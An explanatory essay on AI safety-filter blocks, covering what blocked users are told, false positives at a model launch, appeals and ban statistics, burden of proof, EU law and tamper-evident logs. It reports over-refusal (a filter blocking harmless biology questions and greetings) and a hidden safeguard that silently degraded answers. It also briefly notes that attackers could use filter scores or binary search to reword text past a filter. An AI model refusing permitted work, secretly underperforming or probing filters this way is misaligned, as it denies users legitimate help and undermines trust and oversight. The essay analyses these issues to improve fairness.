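When a provider's filter stops a security investigation, a person can take over, but Bianco of Talos warns that the delay helps the attacker. He wants security teams to set their own guardrails according to the threats they face, and to remove particular safeguards temporarily when someone with authority approves it. He would put these controls in the organization's own software around the model.

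Some filters already allow this kind of customization. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that accepts either a customer's written policy or their list of categories. But adding a customizable filter doesn't switch off the one a model provider runs on its own servers. To avoid that filter, a security team would need the provider's agreement or a model it can run itself.

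The main objection is misuse. An attacker can open a business account or steal one. If someone used the model to help make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people other than the customer. A provider therefore has good reason to keep some limits that no customer can remove, and to check who is asking before relaxing others.

If a verified security team needs the model to read dangerous text but not produce any, a provider could compromise by letting the team relax the input filter for files under analysis while keeping the output filter for weapons. A malware scanner could then read past the nuclear weapon request in UAC-0099's script and report on the code below it, and the output filter would still block any answer to the request. This wouldn't help a team that needs the model to write a working attack to test its own network, so the provider would still have to decide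 whether to trust that team.

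## What are blocked users told today, and how can they appeal?

If Claude's safety filter stopped the hospital user's request today, the software she was using would receive the category "bio" and a one-sentence explanation that her request could enable biological harm. Neither would show that the trigger was in the third file. Most other providers give slightly more or less detail, but they rarely identify the text that caused a block.

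### What a block returns

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the response that a developer's software gets. It contains the stop reason "refusal" and usually one of five categories: cyberattacks, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and general harms. A short explanation comes with the category. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows the same category and explanation fields for an answer that the filter cuts off partway. If a block fits none of the named categories, both fields stay empty. No field gives the filter's score or the trigger's position or source.

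The wording of the explanation has varied. In an example from AWS, which also sells access to Claude, the user is told that the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content" and broke Anthropic's Usage Policy. In Anthropic's current example, the user is told only that the request "could enable cyber harm". This is fairer to someone whose attachment caused the block, because it doesn't mention breaking a rule. But "this request" still covers the user's sentence, the system prompt and every file.

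For one category of block, extracting the model's reasoning, Anthropic advises developers to also check the system prompt, tool descriptions and skills (reusable sets of instructions), because wording in any of these can cause the block. It gives no similar advice about attachments for the biology category.

People who use Claude through another company's app may learn even less. If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, a weaker model answers the blocked request and the response records the switch, but the developer decides whether to show it. For about an hour afterward, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model. Those responses don't repeat the category, because no filter declined the requests. A user who notices worse answers later may have to go back to the first response from the weaker model to find out why.

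The table compares what several services return. The rows marked 2025 describe services as they worked that year and may be out of date.

| Service | What a developer gets | Score or level | Location of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from Anthropic or AWS | Stop code, category, one sentence | None | None |
| Amazon's InvokeGuardrailChecks | Result for each check | Severity score | Only for personal information |
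| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Whether it found an attack | None | User's prompt or a particular document |
| Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models (2025) | Error code and categories | Severity level | None |
| Google's Gemini API (2025) | Block reason and categories | Likelihood level | None |
| OpenAI's API (2025) | Stop code | None | None |

OpenAI also offers a separate moderation service that scores text by category. A developer could run each file through it, but its scores may differ from those of the filter that blocked the request.

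### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It warned that its safety filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Complaints began almost immediately, and Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in application security.

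Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, which is enough to explain the block on "cancer" without a hidden trigger. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small early test, shows how broad the blocking was. It tested Fable 5 through Claude Code on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

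| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The error message said that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy.

The greeting is harder to explain. Famulare wrote that the context held no project files and no tool calls. But it did hold other text he hadn't typed. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code sends each message with the system prompt, tool definitions, the conversation so far and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project.

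Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the bug report, says the block occurred in six consecutive sessions. Famulare concluded that the filter was reacting to this standing text, which included the names of data sources he had connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to outside tools. One source was called "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections", a name that a filter built to stop nearly all biology could easily flag.

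Other evidence supports this explanation. According to MCP Directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, Anthropic warns in its documentation that the first request of a session can trigger a fallback because it carries CLAUDE.md, directory names and the status of the user's code. The exam test also ran through Claude Code, and the filter blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Code's standard text therefore doesn't trigger a block every time, so something particular to Famulare's setup probably triggered this one. Disconnecting the data sources and typing "hello!" again would have helped test this, but Hyrax doesn't mention such a test.

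Famulare described his switch as silent, but Claburn and MCP Directory say that Claude Code notified users when it fell back for biology or cybersecurity.

### Changes that users couldn't see

Anthropic did hide another safeguard, which was meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. When the system detected such work, it made the model less effective without refusing the request or telling the user. Anthropic's Fable 5 technical report listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, and making small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

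The affected users couldn't appeal, because they had no way of knowing that anything had happened. They would have seen only a worse answer, which they could have blamed on their own prompt or the model's limits.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its apology and its reasons for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, it said, could be aimed more narrowly, which let it launch quickly "with very few false positives".

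The point about probing is serious, and it also applies to more detailed block messages. If a filter returned its score and the flagged passage, an attacker could reword that passage until the score dropped below the threshold. The claim about false positives is harder to accept, because Anthropic says that reports from wrongly blocked users help it narrow its filters, and users can't report blocks they don't know about.

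Anthropic began sending flagged requests for AI development to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and its API began returning a reason. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing these requests altogether. AI development is now one of the five refusal categories in the API.

Anthropic also told Claburn that it had made the safeguards too stringent. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had announced a month earlier that he was joining the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". For the biology update in August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter on new examples. These changes should help people like Unutmaz, but they would help Famulare only if the new filter also treats the names of his data sources as harmless.

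### Coding assistants blocked by ordinary files

ClawdBytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) describes a developer who ran a command to display the help text of an updater script for arkenfox, a set of privacy settings for the Firefox browser. Claude Code stopped and reported an apparent policy violation. It suggested editing the message or starting a new session, but these suggestions were of little use because the developer had only asked to see the help text.

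*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), a page by a programmer who maintains add-ons for Claude Code, lists similar bug reports. In one, printing a 17,000-line blocklist during routine system administration triggered a block. In others, users were blocked while installing firmware on their own devices or making their own software more secure. After the first block, some sessions rejected every later message, even "ok", as happened with Anthropic's test string.

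The programmer believes the filter becomes more sensitive as security terms build up in a session. That is plausible for a filter that reads the whole context, but a single passage that stays in the context would produce the same pattern. Removing passages one at a time could distinguish between these explanations.

A block can also start without any change to the files. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers were getting blocks on work that Claude Code had handled days earlier. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. The filter had presumably changed, so someone who looked only for newly added text would have missed the cause.

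Users filed more than 30 reports of false policy violations in Claude Code in April 2026, up from two or three a month in mid-2025, according to SC Media. Complaint counts don't show how often blocks happen, and growth in the number of users could explain part of the rise.

Claude Code's safe mode gives users a crude way to look for the trigger. It turns off CLAUDE.md, skills, MCP connections and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). If a block disappears in safe mode, it probably depended on at least one of them, and the user can turn them back on one by one to find which. If the block remains, the trigger could still be in a directory name or a file, because safe mode doesn't remove those.

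In all of these reports, ordinary scripts, lists and technical terms triggered the developers' blocks, rather than text that somebody had planted. A block message would look the same in either case.

### Where a user can appeal

Anthropic's appeals process covers accounts, not individual blocks. A user whose request is blocked can edit the message or press "Send feedback". Someone doing defensive security work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which can relax the filters on Opus models for approved users. Approval depends on who the user is and what work they do, so the program wouldn't explain why a particular file caused a block. The programmer who collected the Claude Code reports says the program often rejects individual developers automatically.

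Users can file a formal appeal once Anthropic acts against their account. Anthropic warns users if it believes their prompts violate its policy, and it may ban them for repeated violations. It warns API developers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds. A company that serves a hundred hospitals through one account could therefore get a warning over files uploaded by a few of them. Anthropic doesn't publish the thresholds or say whether it checks who wrote the text before counting a violation.

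To dispute a warning, the user e-mails Anthropic with an explanation and their account details. A banned user has to log in to the banned account and fill out a form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team. If Anthropic has paused a whole organization, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. Anthropic gives no deadline for any of these and says replies are taking longer than usual.

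A 2025 copy of Anthropic's appeal form had fields for a name, e-mail addresses and a message, but no separate field for a request ID (the code that identifies a single request) or for the file that might have contained the trigger. The hospital user could explain in the message that the passage came from a published article, but only if she had already worked that out.

She might also have trouble getting her evidence. Banned users can usually export their data, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If the export left out the blocked conversation, she would have to rely on Anthropic's copy to show what the assistant had read.

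OpenAI similarly issues warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and tells users to appeal through a link in the notification e-mail. People who can't find the e-mail about a warning or closure can use a form instead. OpenAI asks for the user and organization IDs, relevant information about the account's activity, and an explanation of why the decision was a mistake. It doesn't say who reviews appeals or how long reviews take.

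OpenAI also asks for the dates of any suspected unauthorized access and the steps taken to secure the account, which helps a user whose password was stolen. Its list doesn't mention text from a web page or attachment, although a user could describe that in the explanation.

Some notices may not include an appeal link. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a banned user said the notice had no such link, only a general suggestion to contact the help center. The user suspected that ordinary administrative commands had caused the ban. This is one person's account.

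### How many appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals and reversals every six months. In February 2025, it reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. In August 2025, it reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. It then reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and, in July 2026, 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

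| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of accounts. The counts aren't enough to tell which of these happened, and some reversals may be of bans from an earlier period.

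They also can't show how many bans were wrong. Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of the number it imposed in the first half of 2026, but most banned users never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The real number is probably lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, and many of the banned accounts may belong to spammers who open new ones instead of appealing.

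Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by cause. The total includes bans for opening accounts from unsupported countries and for other breaches of its terms, which may be unrelated to a safety filter. It leaves out warnings, and blocks that led to no penalty.

Anthropic publishes a separate report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, with data on content moderation and complaints. The report covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025, according to its overview, *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's page on warnings and closures gives no counts. Neither company has said how many penalties it reversed because someone other than the user wrote the text that triggered the filter.

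## What would make an appeal against a block fair?

A fair appeal would let a user show that somebody else's text caused the block, and present that evidence to someone who can change the outcome. Legal scholars worked out most of these requirements before AI chatbots existed, by studying computer systems governments use to make decisions about people.

In American law, due process requires a government agency to give people notice of a decision and a chance to be heard. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that automation undermines hearings because people don't get meaningful notice and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is infallible. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to the system-wide rules that most American proposals focus on. Individual appeals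 matter for safety filters because a filter with a very low overall error rate can still keep blocking one virologist by mistake.

The constitutional duty binds governments, not private AI companies. For those companies, this literature suggests a standard with six requirements: notice, access to the evidence, a stated burden of proof, a reviewer who can reverse the decision, a deadline and a remedy.

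### A single block and a ban

After a single block, the user goes without an answer but isn't accused of anything. Being innocent doesn't entitle her to the answer, since a working method for growing a pathogen is dangerous whoever asks about it. So an appeal only has to settle whether the filter made a mistake and whether the assistant can do the rest of the task.

A ban also involves a judgment about the person, so it needs a much fuller process.

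| Requirement | After a single block | After a warning or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The file or message that triggered it | Every block the provider counted, and the source of each trigger |
| Evidence | The result of a rerun without that text | The saved context, source labels and reruns |
| Burden of proof | None, because nobody is accused | On the provider |
| Reviewer | Software, with a person for hard cases | A person who can lift the penalty |
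| Deadline | Minutes | Days |
| Remedy | The rest of the answer, at no charge | The account restored and the record corrected |

### What attribution adds

Current notices usually give a category such as biology. With attribution, a notice could tell the hospital user that page 14 of the review triggered the filter and that the review came from a file she attached. Attribution can't show whether she had read page 14, so the notice should describe the text rather than her conduct. If she was using another company's app, that company would have to pass the notice on.

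To contest the decision, she would have to get an explanation, check that the provider had examined the right file, and find out whether removing page 14 would lift the block. The provider can test this last point by rerunning the filter without the page, but the edit history that might show who added the passage often belongs to a third party, such as the hospital or Wikipedia.

Adding a human reviewer may not help by itself. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. A reviewer who only reread the pathogen passage and judged how dangerous it looked might well do worse than the filter. But a reviewer can also find out who could edit the file, whether a journal published the passage and what the user does for a living, which is information the filter didn't have. The provider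 could require written reasons that don't rely on the filter's score, to guard against the deference that Citron describes. It could also mix in test appeals with known answers to measure how often reviewers are wrong.

Delay can make even a successful challenge nearly worthless. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the credit company owed her a better explanation. More than five years later, she was still trying to enforce that decision. Attribution can make the technical part of an appeal quick, but it can't speed up the hospital's release of an edit history. If the reruns point to outside text, the provider could restore the account but leave the filter on while it waits for that history.

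To remedy a wrongful ban, the provider should remove the block from any record that affects how it treats the account later. Tracing blocks to their source can also help people who never appealed. If the same web page triggered blocks on 300 accounts, one successful appeal could lead the provider to correct all 300 records.

Building all this would be expensive. Under the usual legal test, from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefits. Citron argues that this test is poorly suited to comparing a high fixed cost with benefits that accumulate over many decisions. Suppose an attribution system costs $2 million and correcting a wrongful penalty is worth $200 to the user (both figures are invented). No single appeal could justify the system, but it would pay for itself after 10,000 corrections, about a quarter of the number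 of bans that Anthropic reversed, for all causes, in the first half of 2026.

### Who should have to prove what?

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a provider has traced 1,000 blocks to a document. The user is innocent in 950 of them and planted the text in the other 50.

The provider first checks whether each user could write to the source and clears those who provably couldn't. This clears 900 of the innocent users, but also five users who planted the text, perhaps by using a second account or asking a friend to post it. The remaining 95 cases, 50 innocent and 45 guilty, go to human review.

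| Rule | Innocent users penalized | Planters penalized | Planters who escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source check, and users must prove innocence but can't | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Source check, then users must prove innocence but can't | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Source check, then the provider must prove guilt but can't | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Source check, then a reviewer who is right 80% of the time | 10 | 36 | 14 |

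The source check resolves most appeals, but planters make up 47% of the 95 cases that remain, up from 5% of the original group. A reviewer who sees only these 95 cases could easily come to think of appellants as probably guilty. But 47% is still short of "more likely than not", so under that standard the reviewer can't penalize someone just for being in this group and needs evidence about the individual.

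How much evidence depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let W be the harm of penalizing an innocent user and M the harm of leaving a planter unpenalized. If p is the probability that the user planted the text, a penalty does more good than harm on average when

p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful ban and letting a planter go are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful ban is four times as bad as letting a planter go, the threshold rises to 80%. If letting a planter go is ten times as bad as a wrongful ban, the threshold drops to about 9%, and the provider would penalize all 95 users.

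M covers only the extra danger from letting the person keep trying, because the filter has already stopped this request and will check the next one. A provider worried about biological weapons therefore can't defend that last figure by counting the full harm of a weapon. The extra danger is larger if the filter misses many attempts, which is a reason to monitor an uncertain case more closely before imposing a ban.

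Repeated blocks can strengthen the case against a user. Suppose 60% of planters trigger another such block within a month, compared with 10% of innocent users. Of the 95 users, 27 planters and five innocent users would then have a second block, so 84% of those with a second block would be planters. But among virologists who read hazardous papers every week, 60% of innocent users might also trigger another block. A second block would then leave the probability that such a user is a planter at 47%.

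The results also depend on how common planting is. If half of the original 1,000 users had planted their text and the check cleared the same proportion of each group as before, about 95% of the users left for review would be guilty. A provider shouldn't assume either figure without investigating a random sample.

When a provider penalizes a user, the provider should carry the burden of proof, because it made the accusation and holds the saved context, the labels and the filter. Users usually can't prove a negative, such as that they have no second account that could edit a web page. The provider can still ask for evidence that only the user has, such as the e-mail that delivered a file. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the reviewer, and only the first should fall on the user. Whether the user had write access to the source of the text should remain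 strong evidence but not conclusive proof, because people who plant text will use other accounts once they learn about the check.

The hospital user probably wouldn't pass that check. Her review was in a folder that 14 staff accounts could edit, and her account may be one of them. She would be among the 95, and would need the journal's copy of the article to show that it already contained the passage.

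### Does EU law give users these rights?

The EU's Digital Services Act already sets out much of this procedure. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store content for users, to give reasons when they restrict content or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The reasons must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the rule applied and the ways to challenge it. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and platforms can't decide those complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide and whose decision doesn't bind the platform.

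These articles probably don't cover most chatbot blocks. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. Article 17 covers hosting services more broadly, and a court might decide that storing chats counts as hosting. If so, the article would apply much more clearly to a ban than to a single refusal, because it expressly covers account suspensions. It might still not cover text that an agent fetched by itself, since the user didn't provide that text.

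The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that apply from January 2027, including risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. An individual right of appeal isn't among them. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, as a "related system". Researchers might then be able to request data on how often outside text leads to penalties, if they can show that this is a systemic risk.

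The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, offers more to someone who has been banned. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a company may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Losing one summary is unlikely to count as a significant effect. Losing an account that someone depends on for work might, although neither the ruling on the phone contract nor the text of Article 22 settles this.

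A provider might not avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve the ban. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, describes an earlier CJEU ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to end a contract. Courts could apply the same reasoning when an employee simply follows a count of filter violations, but the ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another.

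Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, whether or not a decision about them was significant. This could help a banned user get copies of her messages and the record of her violations. The text of a published vaccine review probably isn't her personal data, so she might not get the passage that triggered the filter.

When Article 22 applies, Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the phone case, the credit company had told the customer only that it gave certain data about her equal weight. The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down as a credit risk. The CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand and use to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed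 description of every step is enough. The court suggested that, for profiling like this, it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

That kind of explanation closely resembles the result of a rerun test, such as "Without page 14, the filter would not have blocked your request." But the court was discussing changes to personal data. No court in this case has ruled on whether a company must also test changes to someone else's article.

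The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU announced in October that member states had agreed on a position on a bill to simplify the EU's data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, but it is poorly suited to chatbot blocks. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, an organization that uses an AI system to make a decision has to explain it only for certain high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. A general assistant that refuses to summarize a file isn't one of these high-risk systems. The right might apply to an employer's hiring system if a filter blocked a security engineer's résumé over the word "malware" and the employer rejected the application as a result.

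As Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows, the AI Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, and the amended law doesn't postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2, 2027, so the right is in force but probably has little or nothing to apply to until then. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, published an opinion piece arguing that the right may have limited practical effect even afterward, because the GDPR already provides a similar one.

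### Would explanations help attackers?

Providers have a good reason to keep some details secret, because an attacker who saw the filter's exact score could use it to reword a request until it passed.

Naming the segment that triggered the block reveals much less to an attacker. An attacker who controls the context can already use binary search to find a single trigger among 60 segments in about six tries. Each try may add a violation to the account, so naming the segment spares the attacker some risk as well as the six requests, but it helps an innocent user far more. Someone who plants text in another person's file wouldn't normally see the notice, because the provider sends it to the victim.

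A provider could tell the user which file and page caused the block, while showing the score, the threshold and the exact phrase only to the reviewer. It could stop giving page numbers to an account that repeatedly submits small variations of the same text. For a ban, it should still disclose enough for the user to answer the accusation.

Full secrecy would leave the provider as the only judge of its own evidence. Criminal defendants in the United States have faced this problem. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a New York defense lawyer describes clients who couldn't get information they needed to challenge computer-derived evidence because that information was a trade secret.

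The CJEU rejected a blanket rule of that kind. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The court didn't consider explanations that might help someone evade a safety filter, but the same procedure would work for those too.

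An independent reviewer could receive the full context, the score and the filter version in confidence, and choose which passages to remove before rerunning the filter. The reruns could take place on the provider's computers, so the filter would never leave the company. The reviewer should first rerun the filter on the unchanged context, because a score that differs from the recorded one may mean that the provider has supplied a different version. The user would get a written decision that leaves out the threshold.

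In the phone case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the credit company to disclose other people's scores too, so that the customer could check her own. An appeal reviewer could make a similar comparison confidentially. If 40 unrelated accounts had submitted the same vaccine review, the hospital user would be much less likely to have written the passage.

### Keeping a record that nobody can quietly change

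An independent reviewer still depends on the provider's records, and the provider could alter them before handing them over. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. The provider hashes the record of each block, including the context, source labels, filter version and verdict. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄:

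root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

As before, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces. The provider sends the root to an outside organization every day. When a block occurs, the provider gives the user a signed receipt containing the hash of her record.

Suppose her record is the third. On appeal, the provider supplies that record along with h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The reviewer calculates the root from these and compares it with the outside copy. If the provider has changed even one character of the record, the roots won't match. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Proving one record among a million takes only about 20 other hashes, none of which reveals another user's text.

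If the provider leaves a user's record out of the log, she can use her receipt to prove the omission. But the log, like a signature, would also preserve a label that was wrong from the start.

Privacy is a stronger objection to these records. The hospital's board minutes might contain details about staff or patients who never agreed to have them kept longer on an AI company's servers. But deleting everything quickly would destroy the user's evidence. If a provider allowed appeals for six months but deleted blocked contexts after 30 days, most people would have no evidence left to support an appeal.

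The provider can keep less text and still be able to check it if the log contains a separate hash for each segment. It could save the trigger and the user's request, and keep only hashes of the budget and the minutes. If a reviewer needs the minutes, the user can supply her copy and the reviewer can check that its hash matches. The provider should add a long random number to each segment before hashing it and put that number in the user's receipt. Otherwise, anyone who saw the hash of a short message could guess the wording and test the guess against the hash.

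The provider should keep the saved text until the appeal period ends or, if the user appeals, until it decides the appeal. If it deletes the text earlier, it should not be allowed to count that block toward a penalty. A provider would then gain nothing by destroying evidence, and users who care more about privacy could ask for early deletion without risking their accounts.

### An appeal for the three-file request

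In the invented scores from earlier, the hospital user's full request gets 0.86, above the filter's blocking threshold of 0.80. Without the pathogen passage, it gets 0.04.

1. **The block.** The assistant tells her that page 14 of the review triggered a biology filter. It gives her a receipt and explains that the block doesn't count against her account.
2. **The quick fix.** She agrees to leave out page 14, and the assistant summarizes all three files with a note about the missing page. The provider doesn't charge for the blocked attempt. If she thinks page 14 is harmless, she can ask a specialist to check the filter's decision.
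3. **The accusation.** Suppose the provider later suspends her account after several similar blocks. It has to list each one, identify the triggers and their sources, and explain why it believes she acted deliberately. It also stops any scheduled deletion of the records.
4. **Her reply.** She sends the journal's web address and the e-mail in which a colleague recommended the review. She doesn't have to prove that she never read page 14.
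5. **The technical check.** A reviewer outside the team that runs the filter compares the record with the published root, reproduces the score of 0.86, and confirms that removing the passage lifts the block.
6. **The source check.** The reviewer compares page 14 with the journal's version. If they match, the passage came from the published article. If they don't, the reviewer asks the hospital for the file's edit history, with her permission. A missing history doesn't count against her.
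7. **The decision.** The reviewer repeats these checks for the other blocks and decides within 14 days. Unless the evidence shows that she probably planted a trigger or sought a dangerous method, the reviewer lifts the suspension. The filter may go on blocking page 14. If the suspension stands, she gets written reasons and can take the case to an independent body with access to the confidential evidence.
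8. **The correction.** If she wins, the provider restores her account and conversations and removes the blocks from her record. It then looks for other accounts that it penalized over the same file and corrects those too.
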